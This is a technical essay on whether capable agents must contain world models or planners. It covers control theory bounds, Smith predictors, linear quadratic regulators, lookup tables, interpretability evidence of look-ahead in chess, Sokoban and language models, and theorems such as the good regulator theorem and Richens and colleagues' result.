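At r = 3.7825, x jumps irregularly. The controller waits until x comes near a chosen target, then slightly changes r in proportion to the remaining gap. At this setting, small differences in x grow by an average of about 50% per step, so the controller needs at least 0.59 bits of new information per step to keep x in place. Keeping x within a given interval requires a sensor that measures it to within about two thirds of the interval's width. In simulations of some 10,000 trajectories, the controller came close to this limit.

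### Information from observation, not simulation

The mutual information in the bound is about the state the controller acts on, and the bound has no term for information about the controller's own later actions. A planner that simulates a room for an hour without taking any reading from it is still an open-loop controller, however detailed its simulation. A model can help the planner estimate the present temperature from an old reading, or choose a better action, but more computation can't create information that the planner's observations don't contain.

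*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* describes a game in which success depends on how well the player uses information. A computer picks a random string of five binary digits, and the player enters another. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs its own string. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible. Without seeing any digits, the best strategy reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. Seeing one digit allows 4.85, and seeing all five allows zero, because the player can match the string every time. But a player who sees all five and enters the opposite of each digit leaves the entropy at 5 bits. The essay concludes that mutual information is probably necessary for a world model but not sufficient.

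*Proof Explained* infers from the theorem that a controller must have information about its environment if it reduces entropy by more than any open-loop controller could. *Do-Divergence* gives a related bound for Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a tiny door. The demon can remove n bits of entropy from the gas only if its actions share at least n bits of information with its observations.

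However, an outcome can have low entropy and still be a failure. An office stuck at 5 °C is as predictable as one at 20 °C. *Goal directed optimisation requires information* (2026) shows how this can make the original bound useless. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and an agent's goal is to go out with an umbrella only when it rains. An agent that always stays at home has no information about the weather and is certain to fail, so its outcome has zero entropy. This makes the open-loop term so large that the bound doesn't show that a successful agent needs information about the weather. The essay proves a new bound that does show this, based on how close the outcomes come to a chosen goal.

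*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) makes clear that the original bound also covers only a single act of control. A thermostat can take a new reading every minute, so it can keep correcting the temperature for years while using very little information each time. By doing so, it accumulates the thousands of bits that made the simple measure of optimisation power misleading.

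### Delays and the Smith predictor

Feedback works badly when an action takes a long time to have an effect. Suppose you adjust a shower once a second. Let x be the gap between the water's temperature and the one you want, and let u be the change you make with the tap. Each change takes an extra d seconds to travel through the pipe, so

x(t + 1) = x(t) + u(t − d).

A controller that always corrects a fixed multiple k of the gap x(t) applies the correction u(t) = −k · x(t). With no delay, k = 1 closes the gap in one step. At k = 1.5, the controller overshoots by less each time, so a gap of 8 degrees becomes −4, then 2, then −1. Above k = 2, the overshoots grow.

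Levin and May proved exactly when such a system settles down. In a paper on a more general version of the problem, Matsunaga gives their condition, which in this notation is

0 < k < 2 sin( π ÷ (2(2d + 1)) ).

| Delay d, in seconds | Upper limit on k |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.15 |

Suppose the delay is ten seconds, the water is 1 degree too cold, and you use k = 1. You turn the tap up by 1 degree, feel no change, and turn it up again. By the time the water reaches the right temperature, you have made eleven increases, ten of which are still in the pipe. Ten seconds later the water is 10 degrees too hot. You then overcorrect in the other direction, and the swings keep growing. To avoid this with simple feedback, you would have to correct less than 15% of the gap each second.

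The engineer Otto Smith proposed a better solution in 1957. A Smith predictor uses a model of the process to account for commands that have not yet taken effect. For the shower, this only requires adding them to the measured gap:

z(t) = x(t) + u(t − 1) + u(t − 2) + … + u(t − d).

This sum is the gap that will remain once all the earlier changes have arrived. Setting u(t) = −k · z(t) gives

z(t + 1) = z(t) + u(t) = (1 − k) · z(t),

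so k can again be anything between 0 and 2, whatever the delay. With k = 1, you turn the tap up by 1 degree once. The pending change cancels the measured gap, so you leave the tap alone, and the water is right eleven seconds after you turned it.

Kennaway agrees that a Smith predictor contains a model. The model must have the right delay and the right effect for each command, and it will miscalculate if the water pressure changes. The predictor also needs a record of its recent actions, but it predicts the effects of those actions without predicting what it will do next. It still can't act in advance on a disturbance it hasn't measured. If someone runs a tap elsewhere in the house, the shower will be at the wrong temperature for at least as long as a correction takes to arrive.

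### Irreversible steps and detours

Feedback corrects errors after they appear, so it depends on being able to undo them. A cook can salt a soup by tasting it and adding a little more each time. But if the salt takes a minute to dissolve and the cook tastes and adds more every ten seconds, the soup may end up too salty, and the cook can't take the salt back out. Waiting between small additions would prevent this, but the cook would have to know about the danger before making the mistake.

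In Flint's terms, every optimising system can reach its target from only a limited set of states, and it "dies" if something pushes it outside them. A simple feedback controller measures its distance to the target, which may not indicate how close it is to leaving this set. For example, a robot that always rolls straight towards its charger will roll off a staircase if the charger is at the bottom. An edge sensor would prevent this, but the robot would have one only if somebody had foreseen the danger or its ancestors had been selected for avoiding it.

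A controller can also get stuck when the only route to its target first leads away from it. Suppose the robot is 2 metres from its charger, with a wall in between, and the only gap in the wall is 6 metres to the side. As the robot moves along the wall to the gap, its straight-line distance from the charger rises from 2 metres to about 6.3. If it only makes moves that reduce this distance, it will stay where it is.

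Random tumbling can carry a bacterium away from an obstacle, but long detours are unlikely to happen by chance. A robot choosing among four directions at random would make a particular sequence of ten moves about once in a million attempts.

A planner with a map could find the gap by searching. The robot could also reach the charger by feedback alone if it used walking distance instead of straight-line distance. Someone would first have to calculate the walking distance to the charger from every point on the floor, using a map that shows the wall, and store the results in the robot. Moving along the wall toward the gap would then reduce the distance at every step, so the same simple rule would take the robot through the gap without a search.

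## Policies whose planning was done in advance

Many systems, like the robot with its stored walking distances, make the moves a planner would, but their planning was done before they started to act.

### The linear quadratic regulator

In simple cases, an engineer can do all the planning with pen and paper. Let x be the gap between a system and its target, and let u be the correction at each step, so the next gap is

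x′ = x + u.

Each step has a cost of x² + u², so both gaps and large corrections add to the total. Engineers call the controller that minimises the total cost a linear quadratic regulator, because the system is linear and the cost is quadratic.

A planner that looks one step ahead can't change the present gap, so it chooses u to minimise u² + (x + u)². The answer is u = −0.5x, and the total cost, including the present x², is then 1.5x². A planner that looks two steps ahead can use this result for its second step. It minimises u² + 1.5(x + u)², which gives u = −0.6x. In general, if the lowest possible cost from the next gap onwards is P times the square of that gap, the best correction is

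u = −[P ÷ (1 + P)] · x,

and planning one step further ahead replaces P with 1 + P ÷ (1 + P).

| Steps planned ahead | P | Best first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5x |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.6x |
| 3 | 1.6 | −0.615x |
| 4 | 1.615 | −0.618x |
| No limit | 1.618 | −0.618x |

P stops changing when P = 1 + P ÷ (1 + P), which makes it the golden ratio, about 1.618. With no limit on the number of steps, the remaining problem is the same at every step, so the best move is always −0.618x. A device can store −0.618, measure the gap x and multiply the two. Such a device is a proportional controller, like the simple cruise control, and doesn't look ahead.

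The look-ahead took place when the controller's gain, 0.618, was calculated. That calculation uses P, the total cost of every later gap and correction, assuming each correction is the best one, as in Bellman's equation. The finished controller contains neither P nor the later corrections.

This controller is hard to tell from a planner by its moves alone. Starting from a gap of 10, the controller's fixed rule and a planner that looks four steps ahead and replans after each move both make corrections of about −6.2, −2.4 and −0.9. Random pushes that average zero don't change the best rule, because the controller measures the gap again at each step.

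The planner and the fixed controller do behave differently when the system itself changes. If a new motor makes every correction four times as strong, then x′ = x + 4u, and the old rule turns a gap of x into −1.47x, so each correction overshoots by more than the last. A planner whose model included the new motor would recalculate and use u = −0.236x, which removes about 94% of the gap in one step. The fixed controller can't recalculate because it no longer has the model or the cost function.

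### Explicit model predictive control and lookup tables

Real motors and heaters have limits. If no correction in the example can be larger than 1 in either direction, the best rule has three pieces:

- If x is above 1.618, use −1.
- If x is below −1.618, use +1.
- Otherwise, use −0.618x.

When the model and its limits are linear and the objective is quadratic, the best rule for choosing moves divides the possible states into regions, each with its own simple formula. Explicit model predictive control works out these regions and formulas in advance and stores them. At each step, the controller finds the region containing the current state and applies its formula, so it makes the same moves as ordinary model predictive control without solving a planning problem each time. This suits machines that have to react within microseconds or have very small processors.

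The drawback is storage. Each correction in a plan can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, so a ten-step plan has up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, or up to 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) with two motors. Many combinations never occur, and the example above needs only three pieces however long the plan is, but engineers can't count on needing so few in larger systems.

A lookup table is more general. It lists an action for each situation, so it can store the results of any kind of planning. But if a machine has six sensors with 100 possible readings each, there are 100⁶, or a trillion, situations. At one byte per action, the table takes up a terabyte. Serving 1,000 different goals would take 1,000 such tables.

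The table must be even larger if the system has to learn about its surroundings while it acts. Zhu points out that past events can help a system identify an unknown environment even if it can observe the present state completely. The table then needs an entry for every possible history. One sensor with 100 possible readings can produce 10²⁰ different histories of ten readings.

Like the heating timetable, a lookup table contains the system's later actions, but the system doesn't use them to decide what to do now.

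### How much an optimal policy reveals about its environment

A stored policy need not contain forecasts, but it does contain information about the world. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much. Their environment has n states and m actions, and a list of probabilities specifies where each action leads from each state. An observer begins in complete ignorance, treating all such lists as equally likely, and then learns which policy earns the most reward. This gives the observer exactly

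n · log₂ m

bits of information about the environment. For 1,000 states and 4 actions, that is 2,000 bits.

The proof divides up the set of possible environments:

1. A policy picks one of m actions in each of n states, so there are mⁿ policies.
2. Almost every environment has a single best policy. A tie requires an exact coincidence between probabilities, so environments with ties make up a zero share of the total.
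3. Every policy is best in an equal share of environments. Suppose policy A is best in some environment. Wherever policies A and B choose different actions, swap the effects of those two actions. B now has exactly the results that A had before, so B is best in the altered environment. The swap therefore matches the environments that favour A with an equally large set that favours B.
4. Learning the best policy narrows the possibilities to one part in mⁿ, which is worth log₂(mⁿ) = n · log₂ m bits.

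The result holds whether the agent maximises discounted reward, average reward or, with one minor condition, the total over a fixed number of steps, so it covers far more than the single act of control in Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. But it assumes that the agent observes the whole state, has no memory, never chooses at random and is exactly optimal. The reward must depend only on the state, which excludes the regulator above because its objective also depends on its corrections. The observer's initial beliefs must be symmetric across the actions, though they need not be uniform.

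Two bits per state are just enough to specify which of four actions is best, but not what any of the actions does. An environment with 1,000 states and four actions has 1,000 × 4 × 999 independent transition probabilities, or nearly four million, and the policy leaves almost all of them undetermined.

The figure also depends heavily on the assumption of complete ignorance. If "always turn right" were the best policy, learning this would count as 2,000 bits, although a program needs only a few bytes to store it. In most of the environments the theorem considers, the best policy has no pattern and takes about 2,000 bits to store. Corridors and chessboards are much more regular than these environments. Harwood and colleagues hope to prove a similar result using the length of programs instead of probabilities. They make no claim about the form in which an agent stores its information.

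### Whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure

One might expect a system that behaves like a planner to contain a planner. *Agent structure problem* calls it a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. Scott Garrabrant raised the question in a short 2019 post and warned that neither term had a clear meaning.

A giant lookup table seems to be an obvious counterexample, but Garrabrant replied that producing one might require something with an agent-like architecture to search for it. On this version of the conjecture, the architecture can be in the system, its history, or whatever process brought it to our attention. The regulator fits this version because an engineer planned for it. But this version allows the running system to contain no planner, so it doesn't settle what a system needs while it acts.

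Wentworth's version is about the running system. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) considers a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of their possible states. Wentworth hopes for a theorem showing that such a system very probably contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system gets larger or more powerful.

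Wentworth uses "search" broadly, for any component that accepts a wide range of problems and returns a solution to each, whether or not it compares candidates. This component must interact with the rest of the system only through the problems it receives and the plans it returns. The world model must also be a separate component that takes in observations and answers the search component's queries. A proof must show that the system has these parts, not merely that it behaves as if it did, and must cover environments with hidden state. The result by Harwood and colleagues doesn't cover such environments, so it doesn't solve the problem.

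A system with unlimited storage could keep a separate solution for every problem, but limited storage might force it to keep one general search process that can find all the solutions. Wentworth refers to *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) for this argument from compression.

The easiest part of the argument is to rule out lookup tables, and *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) gives a formula for doing so. If a table stores N inputs and N outputs, all different, even the most compact encoding needs at least

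2N · log₂(2N)

bits. A program of 10,000 bits that gives the right output for 502 such inputs is therefore too short to be a lookup table. It could still be a mixture, for example by calculating the last digit of a number and then looking up that digit.

Showing that a system does not use a lookup table does not show that it uses search. The regulator handles infinitely many gaps with one stored number, and it contains neither a table nor a search process. Limited size therefore favours general search only if no short formula gives good enough answers. That is plausible for an agent that has to deal with many unfamiliar problems, but this part of the argument still needs a proof.

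*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* gets slightly further by considering environments that keep growing. A lookup table has finitely many entries, so it must eventually take the same default action in every new situation. Its success then grows no faster than if it always took that action. A policy whose success grows faster than under any single default action must use at least two different actions in infinitely many situations each. A machine with finitely many internal states can do this only if its states form at least two separate loops that it goes through repeatedly. The essay calls this a long way from agent structure, and even a machine that only tracks whether its input is odd or even has such loops.

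Good planners may also exist without the separate parts that Wentworth describes. In the discussion of *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, a commenter imagined a system that repeatedly draws a batch of possible world models, scores each by how well it fits the data, and adjusts its plan slightly to suit each model in proportion to its score. Given enough time, it would reach the same plan as a system that first worked out what to believe, but it would not store its overall beliefs anywhere. The commenter accepted that this takes more computation, so the conjecture might still hold for the most efficient systems.

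Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a precise statement and proof of Wentworth's conjecture. Alex Altair later led a team that worked on the problem, but *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* reports that the project was too short to find and prove a theorem.

### Chess networks that play without search

Training a neural network is another way to plan in advance. According to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), networks trained on positions annotated by Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, have reached grandmaster level without searching. Stockfish does search, so the networks learned from the results of its planning.

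The network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, also plays very well on its own. Like AlphaZero's network, it learned from a search, by learning to match each move's probability to the share of the search spent on that move. When researchers switch the search off, the network processes the board position once and outputs these probabilities.

One can check that the regulator retains only a number from the planning. Leela's network has many millions of numbers, and nobody chose the kind of rule they implement. The network might recognise patterns in the current position, or it might have learned to look ahead internally.

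In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated each part of a Leela network with a large set of simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. They then removed individual features to see how the move probabilities changed. Many features have clear meanings, such as the squares a bishop can reach or the squares an opposing rook defends. The network assesses different candidate moves largely in parallel.

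In one position, White's queen can give checkmate immediately, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced the low probability to features that put too much weight on defence around White's g2 pawn. A search one move deep would have found the mate. These features show how the network evaluates a move, but they are not evidence that it represents its own later moves, because the mate would end the game.

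### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Some chess sacrifices make sense only because of a later move. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether Leela's network represents the rook move when it chooses the knight move. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't.

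The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test one square at a time. They changed a detail of the position so that the sacrifice no longer worked, ran the network on the changed position, and copied its activations for one square into a run on the original position. If the network then gave the right move a lower probability, its original output must have depended on the information stored on that square.

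Copying the activations for the later move's destination (h4 in the example) had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it reduced the log odds of the right first move by an average of 1.88, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, had an average effect of 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

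The researchers also found a component that passes information from the later move's destination back to the first move's destination. It has 4,096 connections between squares. Cutting the one between those two destinations reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of puzzles, and had a much larger effect than cutting all the others together. A simple classifier applied to the network's activations identified the player's best move after the next one with 92% accuracy.

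Jenner and colleagues found strong evidence of look-ahead, but only in a selected set of difficult positions. Most of these positions involve a piece that the opponent captures immediately, and the effects were weaker in the others. They don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can look further ahead, in some puzzles representing the player's third move and, much more faintly, the fourth. It can also consider more than one line of play. When Cruz disturbed the squares involved in one line, the network often switched to the alternative.

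The results for the opponent's moves are harder to interpret. Cruz could read these moves from the network's activations, but disturbing the activations on their squares had no significant direct effect on the choice of move unless the player also moved to the same square. A tree search, by contrast, can't evaluate a sacrifice without considering the opponent's reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter much, or that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

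These results show that the network represents later moves for its own side, but not yet that it predicts what it will do. In puzzles it solves, the best later move is also the one it would play, so a classifier could be detecting either the best move or the network's prediction of its own move.

### Solutions the network finds and then drops

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles in which the network doesn't play the best move. They worked out which move it would play if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the network would have played the right move after a middle layer but played a different one after the final layer.

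The look-ahead still works in these puzzles. A classifier could identify the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solves. The probability of the right first move again fell when the connection that Jenner and colleagues had found was cut. But the late layers are biased towards safe play. Most of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaces the solution with a quiet move.

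To test this explanation, the researchers adjusted the activations in layer 13 so that the network would put less weight on the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same kind of adjustment raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, though the network also failed some puzzles it had previously solved.

When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the search went to the right move, so training on those positions would have taught the network to play it. The training method therefore doesn't explain the errors. Instead, a preference for safety that works in ordinary games seems to carry over to positions where it doesn't. This is a reason not to infer what a system will do from the look-ahead inside it. However, the detailed tests covered only one network and don't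 show exactly how the late layers produce the preference for safety.

Forgotten puzzles also help to show that the network's look-ahead is closer to the way a tree search treats a later action, as something that would be available and good after a particular first move. It is not a forecast of the network's actual behaviour, because if the network represents the rook's move to h4 but then does not sacrifice the knight, the rook move never happens. If the network did make the sacrifice, it would also follow up correctly, because the researchers included only puzzles where it gives each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier ones have been played.

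The network also cannot be simulating itself in full. To choose the rook move in the normal way, it would need another complete run through its 15 layers, starting from the position after Black's reply. But information about that move already affects its current choice by layer 10 of a single run, so the network must be getting that information from a much shorter calculation.

### Sokoban agents and language models

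In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. Sandmann and colleagues cite Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who found planning inside neural networks trained to play this game. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game or search procedure, though its network has a memory and can perform several rounds of calculation before each move.

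Bush and colleagues used simple classifiers to read from the network's activations, for each square of the maze, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. When they changed the activations to represent a different route, the agent often took it. Its plans also improved when it had extra rounds of calculation before moving.

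This is more direct evidence that a system represents its own later actions than the chess experiments provide. The classifiers learned from the agent's actual later actions, which were not always the best ones. But the agent doesn't seem to form these representations by predicting its own decisions. Changing the representation changes the behaviour, so the representation works as a plan, and it matches the agent's later actions because the agent follows it.

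Language models can also represent words they have not yet written. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a poem whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit". When they introduced "green", the model wrote a line that led up to that word, although "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

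The last word of the line is one of the model's own later outputs, and the model's representation of that word affects the words before it. A model that simulated itself would generate the whole line internally to produce its last word. In these experiments, the model had a final word available first and then wrote a line leading to it.

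## What theorems prove about the models a capable agent must contain

Inspecting a chess network or a language model shows only what that system happens to contain. Proving that every capable agent must contain a model requires a theorem that covers all agents that perform well enough, whatever their design. Researchers have proved several such theorems, and in nearly all of them the model is of the agent's environment.

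### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to prove that regulating a system requires modelling it. In their set-up, the system's state and the regulator's response together determine an outcome. The regulator may choose its response at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. It succeeds if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes.

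Suppose that in some state the best regulator chooses at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes more uneven and so lower their entropy, which means the original regulator was not the best. All the responses that a best regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome. This leaves a rule with exactly one response for each state.

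Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a rule a model of the system, because its responses mirror the system's states. The theorem supports much less than their conclusion that a brain, to be a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the rule could give the same response in every state. For example, if opening a drain empties a tank whatever the water level, a regulator that always opens the drain reduces the entropy to zero, but its rule contains no information about the level.

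The theorem also doesn't cover every good regulator, despite the paper's title. A regulator that chooses at random between two equally good responses does just as well as one with a fixed rule. Conant and Ashby acknowledge this and call such regulators "unnecessarily complex".

### The internal model principle

Control theorists have a more rigorous result, the internal model principle. It treats disturbances, such as a constant push or a regular sway, as the output of a second system. If a controller eventually cancels every such disturbance exactly, and still does so when the controlled system's properties change slightly, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances.

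In cruise control, for example, the controller receives no error signal once the gap between the car's speed and the set speed is zero, so the extra power needed to climb a hill has to come from something inside the controller. The integral term's stored sum provides it, because the sum stays constant while the gap is zero and so can cancel the constant effect of a steady slope. If the road rose and fell in a regular wave every twenty seconds, the controller would instead need an internal oscillator with the same period to keep cancelling the wave after the gap had disappeared.

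The controller must therefore model the hill or the wave, but it doesn't have to model its own decisions. The principle requires exact regulation, so it doesn't apply to a thermostat that lets the temperature vary between 20 and 21 °C. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator*, the standard version covers only linear systems whose properties don't change with time. Nonlinear versions need further assumptions about the system's structure.

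*Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* considers whether the principle is a selection theorem, a result used to infer a system's structure from the behaviour that selection favours. The essay focuses on agent-like structure, which it takes to include both a world model and a search process. An integral controller has no search process, so the principle could establish at most part of this structure.

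*The Algorithmic Regulator* proves a looser result that doesn't assume linearity. Let Δ be the number of bits by which regulation shortens the shortest program that generates the world's output. Let M be the number of bits of information that the world and the regulator share. An observer who starts out considering shorter programs more likely, and then sees the output, gives any particular pair of world and regulator a probability of at most

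C · 2^(M − Δ),

where C is a constant. If regulation saves 100 bits, a pair that shares only 80 has a probability of at most about C in a million. But the shared information could concern any feature of the world, and the theorem does not require the regulator to use it for prediction.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues proved a result that does cover every good regulator, by changing what counts as having a model. They consider the combined states of an agent and its environment. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of these states, all acceptable, that the pair never leaves once inside. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the environment states that occur with that internal state in the set, and interpret the list as what the agent believes.

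Suppose a room warms by 1 °C a minute while the heater is on and cools at the same rate while it is off. A thermostat checks the temperature every minute and switches the heater on at 20 °C or below and off at 21 °C or above. Once the room is in this range, the heater is on only at 20 °C and off only at 21 °C. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 20 °C and "off" as the belief that it is at 21 °C. Someone who believed the room was at 20 °C with the heater on would expect it to reach 21 °C a minute later, and the thermostat does then switch to "off".

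Virgo and colleagues prove that such an interpretation always exists, and that the beliefs always change consistently with the agent's actions and sensor readings. But the beliefs can be trivial. A doorstop, in their example, has only one internal state and so always has the same belief. By contrast, they expect the beliefs attributed to a detective to reflect what the detective really knows about a case. They emphasise that the interpretation depends on choices the observer makes. In the thermostat example, it is the observer who knows how quickly the room warms up.

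The theorem also covers agents that regulate themselves, such as an animal that keeps its body temperature steady. Even these agents' beliefs are about the environment, so the theorem does not require them to have a self-model. Virgo and colleagues use the agent's internal state to encode its beliefs, not as their subject.

### How choices between goals reveal probabilities

Richens and colleagues prove that a sufficiently general agent must contain information that predicts the results of its actions. They consider an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent can see its current state and can reach any state from any other.

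The agent receives a goal and chooses actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With a failure rate of one half, it succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent.

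When a competent agent can achieve its goal in either of two ways, its choice is evidence about which is more likely to succeed. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to repair a machine or alert an engineer.

To measure a single probability, they use a more artificial goal. Suppose a button opens a door 30% of the time, and a robot can succeed in either of two ways:

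- flash a green light, then press the button ten times and have the door open at most k times
- flash a red light, then press the button ten times and have the door open more than k times.

The robot has to commit to green or red before it presses the button. With k = 2, green has a 38% chance of success and red has 62%, so a perfect agent flashes red. With k = 3, green has 65% and red has 35%, so it flashes green. An observer who doesn't know how the door works can give the robot this goal for each value of k, see that it switches to green at k = 3, and estimate the probability as 3 in 10.

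An imperfect agent can switch only slightly too early or too late. At a failure rate of one half, the robot can choose the worse option only if that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It can therefore choose either colour when k is 2 or 3, but it must choose red when k is 1 and green when k is 4. The observer's estimate will be between 20% and 40%.

In general, with N attempts, the number of successes has an average of NP and a standard deviation of √(NP(1 − P)). Richens and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality to show that the agent switches within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the average. Dividing by N turns this into an error in the estimated probability. Each attempt takes two subgoals and the first action takes one more, so n = 2N + 1. The error is therefore at most

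√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time, the maximum error is as follows:

| Goal depth n | No failures (δ = 0) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Even an agent whose success rate is only 1% of the best possible must contain accurate information about its environment if it maintains that ratio on long enough goals. The observer can recover all the transition probabilities by repeating the procedure for every state, action and result. These probabilities are enough to simulate the environment under any policy.

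This is far more than the n · log₂ m bits that Harwood and colleagues found in a policy optimal for a single reward, because here the observer can see how the agent's choices change across many goals. The proof also uses only a small selection of the possible goals, so an agent could fail at many others and still contain the model.

Rare events are an exception. If a transition happens once in a thousand attempts, the maximum error at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the true probability. An agent with no failures at that depth could therefore have a model that gives the event zero probability.

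The early commitment matters because a robot that could press the button a few times before choosing a light could learn how often the door opens during the task. In the theorem, however, the agent's first action determines which option it can complete, and its success is measured against the best possible agent's. Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem means an agent can't be general without learning a world model. But the theorem doesn't show how much of that model an agent needs at the start if it can experiment safely before committing.

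### Agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues' second theorem shows that the argument fails for agents whose goals all concern the next state. Such an agent can be optimal for every goal of this kind without its choices revealing anything about any particular transition probability.

To choose well, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to produce one of the desired states, not the probability that it will. If one button opens a door 30% of the time and another 20%, the agent presses the first, as it would if the figures were 90% and 80%. For the proof, Richens and colleagues consider environments in which all actions have the same effects. Any choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities of those effects, so no procedure can recover these probabilities from the agent's choices.

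The first theorem doesn't cover thermostats, for a similar reason. A thermostat has one target and responds to the present temperature, so it can't be set to choose between long sequences of events.

### Experiments on recovering a model

To test the method, Richens and colleagues randomly generated an environment with 20 states and five actions, in which each action had at most five possible results in each state. They trained agents on records of 500 to 10,000 random steps, then used a simplified version of the method to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

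| Goal depth setting | Average error after 500 training steps | Average error after 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Agents with more experience gave more accurate answers. Longer goals improved accuracy only slightly beyond a depth of 50, probably because most of the remaining error came from what the agents had learned and not from the method of extracting it.

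The extraction procedure worked well even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. However, each agent had an explicit world model and used it to plan. The procedure used only the agents' choices, so the experiment shows that choices can reveal a model that is already there. It doesn't test whether an agent built without an explicit model would develop a hidden equivalent.

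### New environments and causal models

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider agents that must cope with changes in their environment rather than new goals. They prove that an agent with low regret across a large set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. For an optimal agent, the model approaches the true one.

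Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one. Suppose a lamp and a bell always come on in the same step. The transition probabilities can be the same whether the lamp triggers the bell or the bell triggers the lamp, so an agent can plan perfectly for either to come on without knowing which is the cause. If somebody disconnects the lamp, the agent needs to know the cause to predict whether the bell will still ring.

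### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, but requires their failure rate to be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the green and red lights, and then presses the button as required, succeeds exactly half the time. That is always at least half of the best possible rate, but its choices contain no information about the door.

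Below that limit, an observer can still recover the probabilities, though less precisely. For a transition that happens half the time, at depth 101 and with no failures, the maximum error is 0.11 instead of 0.07. Cifuentes suggests that randomness lets an agent avoid learning exactly which option is better.

The extension also covers agents that can't see the true state of their environment, even if every state looks the same to them. In complete darkness, the robot can still flash a light and then wander about, pressing buttons at random. Because the goal has no time limit, it will eventually press the right button ten times. The robot needs to know how often the door opens to choose the right light, but it doesn't need to know its own location. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if speed mattered.

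It also depends on goals that refer to the true states. If the goals concerned only the robot's observations, and every state looked the same to it, the robot could act optimally without knowing the transition probabilities.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are sufficient for agents that don't randomise. The observer can ask the agent to choose between some number of successes in a row and some number of failures in a row. Suppose a perfect agent prefers seven failures in a row to one success, but prefers one success to eight failures in a row. Then the probability of success p satisfies

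(1 − p)⁸ ≤ p ≤ (1 − p)⁷,

which puts it between 18.8% and 20.4%.

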